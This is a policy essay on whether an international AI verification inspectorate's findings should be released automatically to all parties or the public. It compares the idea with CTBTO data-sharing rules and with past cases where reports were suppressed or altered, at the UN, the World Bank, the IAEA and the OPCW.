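# Automatic publication and equal data distribution as a check on suppressed AI verification findings

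## An AI inspectorate and the ways its results could be released

An AI inspectorate is a proposed international body that would check whether states and companies keep to an agreement limiting AI development. The idea comes from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the nuclear test-ban organisation uses a worldwide network of sensors to detect test explosions.

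An AI inspectorate could learn something that one of its members wants hidden. If that member is powerful, it may pay much of the budget or have a say in who runs the Secretariat, the inspectorate's permanent technical staff. One proposed safeguard is a rule that results go out at a set time, without anyone's approval, either to every state that has joined the agreement (each of them a Party) or to the public. The test-ban organisation's data centre already distributes sensor data to member states in a similar way.

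### What an inspectorate would check

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months in large data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that chips are easier to place under verifiable controls than data and algorithms, the other inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects. Most verification proposals therefore start with chips.

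*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through three verification tasks. The first is to establish where the chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to make sure none go missing, or they could verify the chips' rough location from how quickly the chips respond to servers in known places. The second is to check that known chips are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size. The third is to confirm that a model being evaluated, or tested for what it can do, is the same one that the developer trained or deployed.

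Checking the size of training runs is largely bookkeeping. A data centre keeps a registry of the jobs its chips perform. The verifier checks the entries, for instance by re-running some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, and the operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose an agreement capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps counted to measure a run's size). A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, working at 40 per cent of that peak, would take 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 7 million hours, to reach the cap. A site with 50,000 such chips has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its operator must account for at least 29 million of them. Unexplained chip-hours must also be added up across months and sites, because a developer can spread one run over several data centres.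 Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring may have to cover even fairly small facilities.

What would the inspectorate hold in its files? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification, and each would produce its own kind of record:

- logs of chip activity, from security features inside the chips
- traffic between chips, from taps on the network
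- power use and similar measurements, from sensors outside the chips
- reports from whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence that states collect for themselves

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) adds a hardware inventory to these. The inventory is an itemised list of the chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment at a site, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that facilities send to the IAEA.

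Baker and colleagues also distinguish declared from undeclared computing. Logs, taps and meters cover sites that the inspectorate knows about. Evidence of a secret data centre would more likely come from a whistleblower or from national technical means (a state's own satellites and other intelligence collection). The inspectorate would see that intelligence only if the state chose to share it.

Much of the verification equipment has not been built yet. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about the short run because they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

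### Official proposals as of December 2026

No AI inspectorate exists. The most direct official proposal for one is a line in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland and other leaders. It asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026) reports that the coalition had grown to more than 30 countries, most of them European, by mid-October. Komaitis doubts that a single new institution is the right answer and prefers a network of separate expert bodies like those that run the internet.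 A network would have no single head who could withhold a result, but it would need a common rule for sharing results.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, disagree about whether AI should be governed globally. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against any drift "toward global governance", and China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

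Washington and Beijing have agreed on narrower measures. They will set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, their presidents also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this will work.

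Two other texts touch on release. Nine national leaders and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, and the Government of the Netherlands then published it. It commits the signatories to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This is the nearest thing to an official release rule for AI, but it does not specify who decides what is sensitive. Three weeks later the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposed a "Manchester Compact". The compact has no inspectorate, but independent experts could check how developers manage risks, and governments and the public would hear about those risks.

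### From sensor to public

No real AI inspectorate exists to observe, so this section uses a hypothetical one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches an agreement between the United States and China in which laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters produce tamper-evident records of chip use. A joint technical secretariat compares the records with chip inventories and asks for an inspection when they don't match. Suppose the 50,000-chip site from the earlier example is under this system, and the registry accounts for only 26 million of the month's 36 million chip-hours. The unexplained 10 million would be enough for a run over the cap. News of this gap has to pass through seven steps, and somebody can stop it at each one.

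1. Sensor. Power meters show the site running near full load all month. The operator can tamper with a meter, and the host government can refuse to have it installed.
2. Transmission. The readings travel to the inspectorate. The operator or the host government can cut the link, or send the data late and blame a fault.
3. Analysis. A technician sets the readings against the registry and notices the gap. A supervisor can give the file low priority, or assign it to nobody.
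4. Draft finding. The technician writes that the site probably hosted an undeclared run above the limit. Senior staff can ask for softer wording, or for another round of questions to the host government.
5. Report. The head of the Secretariat signs a report that contains the finding. The head can leave the passage out or put off signing, and a governing council of states may be able to send the text back.
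6. Distribution. The report goes to whoever is entitled to it. The head or the council can shorten the list of recipients or hold the mailing.
7. Public knowledge. A recipient, or the inspectorate itself, makes the result known. A government that received the report can classify it, perhaps to spare an ally.

How much a release rule protects depends on the step at which it takes effect. If the Parties receive raw monitoring data (the unprocessed output of meters, logs and cameras) as soon as it arrives, officials no longer control steps 3 to 6, because each Party can do the analysis itself. A rule limited to signed reports protects only step 6. No release rule can protect steps 1 and 2, because they happen on the inspected state's territory.

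Releasing data early in the chain has two drawbacks. Meter readings can be released without anyone's judgement, but they do not establish that a state broke the rules. That takes a finding, which is a conclusion that inspectors draw from the data and that someone must be willing to write down. The missing chip-hours might come from a forbidden training run, a badly kept registry or a permitted military programme that the host prefers not to describe. The IAEA deals with this kind of ambiguity by comparing what a state declares with what IAEA inspectors collect and with open sources and other outside information, as Krawec explains, and it reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. A Party that received only the meter readings would have to do this work alone. Raw data from AI sites may also reveal more about a country's industry and armed forces than a finding would.

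### What counts as suppression

Suppression means stopping, delaying, weakening or altering a finding because it is unwelcome, rather than because it is wrong or legitimately secret. The definition includes delay because a late finding can be worthless. Daley observes that a regime that detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

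The definition of suppression depends on motive, which is hard to observe. Suppose the head of the Secretariat holds back the draft about the 10 million chip-hours. This is honest correction if a meter was faulty, and legitimate secrecy if the head is removing the location of a secret military cluster but keeping the conclusion. It is suppression if the head is responding to the host government's threat to stop paying its dues. In all three cases, outsiders see only that the report has not appeared.

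Some signs help distinguish legitimate changes to a finding from suppression. An official correcting an error can keep the original on file and give a reason that another analyst can check, and one protecting a secret can remove the detail but leave the conclusion in place. Daley recommends a similar approach for sensitive tests of verification methods, in which an expert panel would protect the methods but release the conclusions and the range of uncertainty.

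Weakening a finding is the hardest form of suppression to catch, because officials can justify it with real doubts. Daley recalls the long argument over whether a state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, and opponents of a test ban could always pick the assumptions that made it look easiest. An official who wants a finding to have no effect can similarly keep adding true caveats until no accusation remains.

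### Four release rules

A release rule lays down what goes out, to whom, when and on whose decision. Proposals for an inspectorate could adopt any of four.

Under discretionary release, the head of the Secretariat or a council of member states decides case by case whether and when to release a result. The head can protect a secret, wait for a second measurement, or give a government time to fix a problem before its rivals learn of it. Discretion also puts the power to suppress a result in one office, where a powerful state knows to apply pressure.

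Selective release sends results to a few chosen powers, such as the states with the largest AI industries. This keeps secrets within a small group, but the other Parties have to trust that group. Its members may all prefer to keep quiet about a finding, perhaps because each has something to hide. This problem would not arise in Daley's two-country agreement, because the two powers are the only Parties.

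Equal distribution gives every Party the same material at the same time, whether or not the public also gets it. A government that dislikes a result cannot keep it from a rival, and the Secretariat cannot tell one government more than another. But more governments hold the material, and any of them may leak it.

Publication cannot be undone, and it gives the material to everyone, including states outside the agreement, competing companies and anyone who might want to steal a model.

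Any of these releases is automatic only if it happens by rule, at a set time and without anyone's approval, regardless of who receives the material. If a council must vote before anything goes out, it can withhold the material from every Party and still satisfy a rule of equal distribution. The safeguard considered here is automatic release, either to all Parties equally or to the public.

### The argument for automatic release

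The case for the safeguard depends on five premises, all of which must hold for the rule to deter a state that can pressure the inspectorate.

1. Results are buried by people who control their release. If inspection bodies seldom do this, or if results more often disappear for other reasons, the rule cures a minor complaint.
2. Automatic release removes that control. It may instead push control back to an earlier step, such as the decision whether a draft counts as a finding at all.
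3. The data reach the inspectorate in the first place. A state that expects immediate release has more reason to keep a sensor out or to cut a link.
4. Recipients can tell what the data mean. A small country with a month of power readings may have nobody able to interpret them, and two large ones may read them in opposite ways.
5. Being known to have broken the rules costs a state something. Daley would have the parties settle the consequences in advance, among them stricter inspection and the loss of reciprocal market access. Without some such cost, a powerful state could let the finding go out and carry on with its training run.

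## How the nuclear test-ban organisation distributes its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, and the states that signed it set up an organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, to prepare its verification. The CTBTO has sent its sensor data to member states every day since 1999, and no official has to approve each release. The treaty has a more cautious rule for the reports of inspectors, who would observe far more than a seismometer can detect.

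### From the stations to Vienna

The sensors make up the International Monitoring System. The full design has 321 stations, which Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, list by type:

- 170 seismic stations, which record vibrations in the ground
- 11 hydroacoustic stations, which listen for sound in the oceans
- 60 infrasound stations, which pick up sound in the air too low for people to hear
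- 80 radionuclide stations, which filter the air for radioactive particles (40 of them should also detect radioactive gases)

Another 16 laboratories analyse samples. By the end of June 2025, 301 stations were in place and the organisation had certified 292 of them, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025).

States own and operate the stations on their territory, although the Secretariat has authority over the network. A host state could therefore tamper with the data at the source. To guard against this, each station signs its data with a secret digital key kept in a tamper-resistant device, and any recipient can use the signature to check whether the data has been altered. Seismic stations also report whether the equipment vault door is open. The data then travels to Vienna over a closed network of satellite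 and ground links, with a specified delay of less than five minutes.

Signatures expose altered data, but they cannot make a station transmit, and stations have stopped transmitting at awkward moments. Most gaps have ordinary causes, such as the power cuts and cable-eating rodents mentioned in CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. The specifications call for seismic stations to deliver more than 98 per cent of their data. In 2024 the certified stations in the primary seismic network, whose 50 stations transmit continuously, averaged about 88 per cent.

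### Automatic lists and reviewed bulletins

The Secretariat's International Data Centre turns these readings into lists of events. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes the procedure for seismic, underwater and infrasound data. Software first searches each station's stream for signals and measures their time, size and direction. It then matches signals from different stations that came from the same event and estimates where the event took place. An event needs signals from at least two primary stations to enter the automatic lists, and at least three to enter the later, reviewed bulletin.

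| Product | Delivery time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Close to real time | Stations |
| Standard Event List 1 | 1 hour | Software, using primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
| Standard Event List 2 | 4 hours | Software, adding auxiliary seismic and infrasound stations |
| Standard Event List 3 | 6 hours | Software, adding data that arrived late |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Target of 10 days now, 2 days once the treaty is in force | Analysts |
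| Standard Screened Event Bulletin | After the reviewed bulletin | Software, removing events that look natural |
| Automatic Radionuclide Report | At least 2 days after the material reaches a station | Software |
| Reviewed Radionuclide Report | About 3 days after sample collection | Analysts |

No one intervenes before the third list is produced. Analysts then check every event on it. They discard false events, correct locations, separate events the software merged, and search for any it missed. This review matters because the automatic lists are unreliable. In the dataset used in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), experts rejected more than 58 per cent of the automatic events.

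The organisation then screens out events that look natural. Earthquakes and explosions produce different patterns of seismic waves. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, a station in South Korea recorded large P-waves (the faster waves, which arrive first) followed by much smaller S-waves. An earthquake in the same region in 2002 had produced the reverse pattern. Depth is another criterion, since nobody can set off a bomb hundreds of kilometres underground. The screened bulletin keeps the events that look artificial and those that the software cannot classify.

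Seismic data can show that an explosion took place, but not reliably that it was nuclear. Confirming that requires detecting radioactive particles or gases, which may take days or weeks to drift to a station. Analysts use weather data to trace them back to the area they could have come from.

The CTBTO's website lists a two-day delivery time for the reviewed bulletin, but this standard will apply only when the treaty is in force. The current target is 10 days, according to data-centre staff (Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*). In 2008 analysts took four to six days to finish their review, while the three automatic lists took two, six and twelve hours, according to the CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*. The software has since become faster, but the analysts have fallen behind. The number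 of events has grown much faster than the number of analysts, and Qorbani and colleagues estimate that at least a fifth of the workload is more than they can handle.

A funding shortfall could make this worse. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about the organisation's frozen budget and urged members in arrears to pay. A large contributor that paid late could slow the review without breaking any rule on release. The raw data and the automatic lists depend much less on staff time than the review does.

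The early lists also make it harder to hide an event during the review. If a supervisor in Vienna told an analyst to delete a suspicious explosion, every member state would already have the third automatic list and the raw signals behind it, and could see that the event had disappeared. But many events disappear in review. Between June 1999 and May 2023 the software listed 1.27 million events and the reviewed bulletins contained 760,000, so on average at least 58 automatic events a day were removed, nearly all of them presumably for good reasons. To pick out the one improper deletion, a government would have to be watching the place in question or re-analysing the data itself.

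### The legal rule

Article IV of CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) covers verification, and its paragraph 14 contains the main data-sharing rules. Paragraph 14(e) requires the Secretariat to share "all data, both raw and processed", with every Party, along with any reports it produces from them. Paragraph 14(f) requires it to give every Party "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data".

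Paragraph 18 gives each Party a corresponding right of access to all data made available to the data centre. Paragraph 9 is broader and requires the organisation to make information from the whole verification regime, including inspections, available to all Parties. The Protocol, a technical part of the treaty with the same legal force, also requires the data centre to offer "automatic and regular forwarding" of its products. States can receive all the raw data, the bulletins or their own selection.

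Four provisions on confidentiality limit the rule:

- Article II, paragraph 6: the organisation may request only the data it needs, and must take every precaution to protect confidential information about civil and military activities.
- Article II, paragraph 7: a Party must keep confidential whatever it receives in confidence from the organisation, and may use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the treaty.
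- Article IV, paragraph 7: a Party may protect sensitive installations and prevent the disclosure of confidential information unrelated to the treaty.
- Article IV, paragraph 8: "all necessary measures" must protect confidential information about civil and military facilities that comes to light during verification.

The text gives an official little support for using these limits to hold back an awkward sensor measurement. Paragraph 14(e) refers to the confidentiality provisions only in describing each Party's responsibility for how it uses the data. The Secretariat's duty to hand over the data has no such condition. Paragraph 9, by contrast, begins "Subject to paragraph 8", so a head of the Secretariat who wanted to withhold something that inspectors had seen at a military site would have a much better legal argument.

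States still have some control over the screened bulletin through the operational manuals, which contain the criteria for screening out events. The Executive Council, a body of 51 states, must approve changes to the manuals. A state that feared detection could lobby for criteria that screen out more events, but it would gain little because the other Parties would still have the unscreened bulletin and the raw data. The Protocol also entitles each Party to have the data centre apply that Party's own screening criteria automatically and free of charge.

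The data centre also leaves the most sensitive decision, whether an event was a nuclear test, to each government. Under paragraph 18 of the Protocol's first part, its products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which remain the responsibility of the Parties. Its bulletins give the time, place and size of an event and how well it fits the screening criteria. Because the data centre makes no findings of violation, there is no accusation for a powerful state to press it to soften. The drawback is that governments can interpret the same data differently, as they have over an event in June 2020 near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

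A small country may be unable to determine the source of an event alone. The CTBTO encourages members to set up national data centres, often in an earthquake institute or a radiation-monitoring agency, and supplies software and training. A Party can also ask experts at the International Data Centre to help identify the source of an event. The result counts as that Party's own product, but paragraph 20(c) of the Protocol requires that it be available to all the others. This stops a government from using the Secretariat to gather intelligence for itself alone. But the Protocol does not require a Party to share the results of its national screening.

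Equal distribution also applies only to data from the shared network. Article IV lets each state use national technical means and does not oblige it to share the results, so a country with a large intelligence service will still know more than states without one.

### Who can see the data

The organisation sends data and bulletins through secure accounts to authorised users in countries that have signed the treaty. Journalists and members of the public have no such accounts, so this is not publication. The word "open" in paragraph 14(f) means open to the Parties.

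People without direct access to the data can get some of it indirectly. The CTBTO gives its Reviewed Event Bulletin to the International Seismological Centre, which includes it in a free public bulletin, as Coyne and colleagues explain. Scientists can request recordings through the Virtual Data Exploitation Centre platform. A US defence agency has also put older bulletins online, but after a long delay. In 2011, its archive of the Vienna bulletins covered only 2000 to 2004.

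According to *Nuclear Testing*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, member states argued for years over whether anyone should use the data for purposes other than verifying the test ban. The CTBTO's network detected the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people, but no arrangement existed for sharing the data with those who could have used them. The disaster helped persuade governments to permit some civil uses, and the network now also supplies data to tsunami warning centres. Researchers must still submit a proposal for the particular dataset they want.

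The difference between distributing data to governments and publishing it matters most for suppression when governments share an interest in silence, because all of them could decline to mention a measurement. With more than 180 signatories, this is unlikely for a clear explosion, particularly since earthquake scientists have their own instruments. It is easier to imagine for an ambiguous signal that few governments have analysed.

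### A different rule for inspection reports

Sensors may leave doubt about what happened, so the treaty also provides for on-site inspections. Any Party can request one, citing data from the network, its own national technical means, or both. The Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, must pass the request to the state concerned within six hours and to all other Parties within 24. The Executive Council then has 96 hours to decide. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

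If the Council approves, inspectors arrive within six days of the request. Their report describes what they did, what they found and how much access the host gave them. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may attach their own observations to the report.

Under Article IV, paragraph 63, the Director-General sends the draft inspection report to the inspected state before anyone else outside the Secretariat sees it. The state has 48 hours to comment. It may also identify information that it considers unrelated to the inspection and wants kept within the Secretariat. The Director-General must consider the state's proposed changes, "wherever possible incorporate them", and attach its comments to the report. Under paragraph 64, the Director-General then promptly sends the report to the requesting state, the inspected state, the Council and all other Parties. The Council and the other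 Parties also receive laboratory results, relevant network data and both states' assessments. The Council considers whether a violation has occurred.

The inspected state therefore has no veto, and every Party receives the report. But this procedure leaves much more room for pressure than the rule for sensor data. The phrase "wherever possible" could cover removing a secret map reference or weakening a central conclusion. The inspected state has a 48-hour deadline, while the Director-General only has to act "promptly". There is also no report unless at least 30 Council members vote for an inspection.

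Other provisions make abuse easier to spot. All Parties know that an inspection is under way, so a missing report would attract attention. The report must include a factual description of the access granted and record any refusal to admit the requesting state's observer. The treaty forbids the staff to take instructions from governments and forbids governments to try to influence them. But it does not require the Director-General to send the other Parties the original draft, so they may be unable to see what changed during those 48 hours.

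No one has yet applied these rules in a real case, because the treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption. It cannot take effect until 44 named states that had nuclear power or research reactors when negotiations ended ratify it, and only 35 have done so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but it is not one of the 44.

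Until the treaty enters into force, a preparatory commission of the signatory states runs the network and the data centre provisionally. The United States, Russia and China receive the data as signatories, although none of them is legally bound by the treaty as a Party. Nobody can order an inspection yet, so the CTBTO can only rehearse one. Namibia was due to host its next field exercise in late 2026. The commission has shared sensor data daily for decades, but the rule for inspectors' reports remains untested.

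### Why governments could accept automatic release

The nature of the sensors probably explains much of this. A seismometer records ground movement, mostly from earthquakes and quarry blasts. Some of the data can be sensitive, because underwater microphones pick up oil and gas companies' surveys of the seabed and radionuclide stations can detect releases from civil nuclear plants. But the instruments are outside the facilities that governments most want to protect, often thousands of kilometres away, and reveal very little about how a weapon works or what a laboratory is building.

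The data also have no commercial owner. States own the stations, and the CTBTO pays most of the running costs and stresses that the data belong to its member states, so no company has to hand over trade secrets. Withholding data would often achieve little anyway, because national data centres can combine the network's data with readings from local stations and other global networks.

An AI inspectorate would have neither advantage. Its chip logs and network taps would sit inside a company's data centre and record that company's work. In this respect they resemble an on-site inspection more than a seismometer. The treaty's negotiators let the inspected state see the draft report of an on-site inspection first.

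## How findings are buried, and what a duty to release would prevent

A government that sees a draft early can press for changes before others see it. Russia did this in August 2018, after a UN panel gave Security Council members a confidential report on breaches of the sanctions against North Korea. Much of the dispute that followed was public, so outsiders can work out who acted and at which step. Leaks and investigations have revealed similar details about a few other disputes. These cases can help test the first two premises of the argument for automatic release: that people who control the release of results bury them, and that a release rule would take this control away.

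### A blocked report and a dissolved panel

The Panel of Experts assisted the UN Security Council's North Korea sanctions committee and reported twice a year on who was breaking the sanctions. *DPRK/Non-proliferation Briefing* (2018), by Security Council Report, a non-profit organisation that follows the Council, describes how one of these reports was blocked. The experts sent their midterm report to the committee in early August and had until 7 September to submit it to the full Council. Russia objected to parts of it and complained about leaks to the press. The experts then accepted some of Russia's amendments and submitted a new version. Each Council member has two days to object before such a report goes to other UN members. The United States objected because of the changes, and the report was not released. It was still unpublished at the end of October, according to Security Council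 Report's *November 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018).

At the UN Security Council's *8353rd meeting* (2018), the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, said that evidence of Russian violations had vanished from the open part of the report. Russia had apparently threatened to block the whole report unless the experts removed it. Haley had already criticised the experts for "caving to Russian pressure" (Lederer, 2018, *US accuses Russia of altering North Korea sanctions report*). Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that consulting states about a report's content was normal and that the panel had ignored Russia's answers to its questions. He said the passage on a Russian company was still in the report, but in a confidential annex and with more detail. All the experts, including the American, had signed the new version.

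Part of the argument was over how much oil North Korea had imported. DW's *Russia stops release of UN North Korea report* quotes a diplomatic source who said Russia disliked a finding that North Korea had exceeded its 2018 cap on oil imports. Haley told the Council that the country had obtained more than 800,000 barrels of refined petroleum in eight months, against an annual limit of 500,000. Nebenzia said Russia had asked Washington for evidence two months earlier and was still waiting. The ambassador of Côte d'Ivoire thought the main obstacle was that Council members could not agree on how to count the oil.

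Even by Russia's own account, it negotiated over the wording of a draft that accused it, and a passage about a Russian company was moved out of public view. Russia could fairly ask for its answers to be published, but the panel could have attached them to the report without moving the accusation.

If a rule had required the report to go to every UN member on 7 September, whatever the Council thought of it, the American objection would not have stopped the release of the edited text. Russia could not have credibly threatened to block the report either. If Haley was right that this threat led to the edits, the rule would have protected the report's wording as well as its timing. Releasing the August draft as well would have done more, because every government could have compared the two versions.

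Security Council Report notes that the panel's earlier final report, for 2010–2011, did not become public because China raised concerns in the committee. An automatic release date would have made it public despite those concerns.

In 2024 Russia went further and vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April. A release rule could not have helped, because no panel remained to write reports. Russia and China had argued that the Council should ease the sanctions. Western governments accuse Russia of breaking the sanctions by taking North Korean arms.

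Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then formed a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Neither Russia nor China belongs to it, so neither can block its reports. But it had published only two reports in nearly two years, and some Council members seem to feel that it lacks the authority of a body the Council set up, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

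The panel was easy to end because it needed regular renewal by a Council in which Russia has a veto. An AI inspectorate whose mandate lapsed unless the major powers renewed it would have the same weakness. Each renewal would also give those powers a way to punish the inspectorate for the previous year's findings. The test-ban treaty has no expiry date.

### Altered rankings at the World Bank

The World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Nobody blocked its release on 31 October 2017, but staff had already changed the figures for China.

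The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how this had happened. Machen, Jones and colleagues (*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, 2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Chinese officials had complained for months about their country's ranking, which had been 78th the year before. The Bank was negotiating with its member states for more capital at the time, and it needed China's support.

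On 11 October the Bank's research department told the president's office that China would fall to 85th. Five days later a manager approved the report with that ranking and authorised sending it to the printer. The next day, aides to the president, Jim Yong Kim, met the report's managers to discuss how China might rank higher. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. Using only the higher-scoring of the two Chinese cities surveyed would have raised other countries as well.

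The managers then looked for data points that they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries' results. They changed three, including the score for a Chinese law on secured loans, about which experts disagreed. China's score rose by almost a point, and its ranking returned to 78th.

The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes. According to the Associated Press' *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021), they concluded that Georgieva and an adviser had pressed for them, and Georgieva disagreed with the findings. The investigators stressed that they were not accusing Chinese officials of misconduct. China had complained, as other countries did, and people inside the Bank made the changes. A powerful state may not need to threaten an inspectorate that depends on its money.

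A duty to publish *Doing Business 2018* on time would have changed nothing. Publishing the underlying data with it might not have exposed the problem, because the altered data would have produced the altered ranking. An outsider would have had to check the experts' original answers, and would have found that the experts really did disagree about the loan law. But if the manager's approval on 16 October had triggered publication, the report would have gone out with China in 85th place.

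The data took more than three years to correct. Staff reported irregularities internally in June 2020, and the World Bank's *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020) announced the corrected data. Employees told the investigators that they could not challenge an order from the top without risking their jobs. Some were on short-term contracts and would have lost the right to stay in the United States along with their jobs.

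The investigation also covered the 2020 edition, in which staff moved Saudi Arabia above Jordan in a list of the most improved countries, although they had checked Jordan's data and found it correct. The Bank ended the series in 2021. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls that he had warned about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

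### An unpublished analysis of Iran

In 2009 the United States, France and Israel pressed the IAEA to publish more about Iran, but its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, resisted.

The dispute concerned "Possible Military Dimension of Iran's Nuclear Program", a document that senior IAEA officials had drafted. Jahn's *Nuclear agency says Iran can make bomb* reports that these officials believed Iran could make a nuclear bomb and had worked on a missile system to carry one. The governments said that ElBaradei was withholding this analysis as a "secret annex".

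In *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, ElBaradei told the agency's Board of Governors that the Board had received all relevant information that the staff had "critically assessed". He called allegations to the contrary baseless and described them as an attempt to influence the Secretariat, which the IAEA's Statute forbids. The agency repeated in *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009) that it had no concrete proof of a weapons programme.

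Two weeks later the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, put parts of the document online in *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009). Readers still disagreed about how much it proved. The institute thought much of the data had come from an Iranian recruited by German intelligence, whose wife had smuggled it out of the country. Experts it consulted said that so much test data would be hard to fake, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Secret Iran nuclear report*. Porter (2009), in *Leaked Iran Paper Based on Intel that Split IAEA*, argued that the document rested almost entirely on intelligence papers whose value the agency's own staff disputed, and that it contained suspicions but no real evidence. US officials stood by their assessment that Iran had stopped weapons work in 2003.

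An automatic release rule that covered only finished findings would not have made the document public, because ElBaradei said the material had not passed the agency's assessment. Whoever decides when an assessment is complete can keep a result outside such a rule indefinitely. This is the weak point of the second premise, and the agency could exploit it without breaking any rule on distribution.

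A rule that covered drafts would have released the analysis, but that might have been a mistake, because the Secretariat would have published claims from foreign intelligence services that it had not managed to confirm, at the urging of governments that already believed them. But Board members were making decisions about Iran without knowing what some of the agency's own experts thought.

The agency set out the suspected activities in detail only in November 2011, under a new head. No earlier IAEA report had described them so precisely, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report says Iran nuclear weapons work continued til 2009*. Iran's ambassador called the report unprofessional and politically motivated. The IAEA restricted the report's distribution until 18 November (IAEA, 2011). The two-year gap may show that ElBaradei had suppressed an unwelcome finding, or that the agency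 needed the time to test it.

### The dispute over Douma

There is similar uncertainty about the investigation of a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a fact-finding mission, which reported in March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to identify who was responsible.

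Leaked documents then revealed that two of the organisation's inspectors disagreed. One had examined the evidence on two gas cylinders found in Douma and thought they were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. This would suggest that the Syrian government's opponents had staged the scene. The other had complained in June 2018 that edits to a draft interim report misrepresented the evidence, partly by leaving out how small the measured traces of chlorinated chemicals were.

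The OPCW published its reply in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. It said that both men had worked from incomplete information and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. It also said that the inspector who assessed the cylinders was not a member of the mission, and that the investigation continued for months after the other man left.

In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, which did have a mandate to name those responsible, reported on the attack. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team had identified. The team also looked into the claim that the attack was staged and found no support for it.

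That conclusion makes it much less likely that the mission's report was wrong. It does not settle whether managers treated the dissenting inspectors fairly in 2018, and people who distrust the OPCW will discount a second report from the same organisation. Automatic release of the final report would not have helped, since the OPCW published it anyway. But if the mission had included the inspectors' objections and its replies, readers could have judged both in March 2019. Instead the objections were leaked, which made it look as though the OPCW had tried to hide them.

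### The unpublished US framework for testing AI models

Governments have begun to make similar choices about AI. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before their release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but did not publish it. This was selective release in the sense used earlier, and the recipients included the companies whose models the government would be testing.

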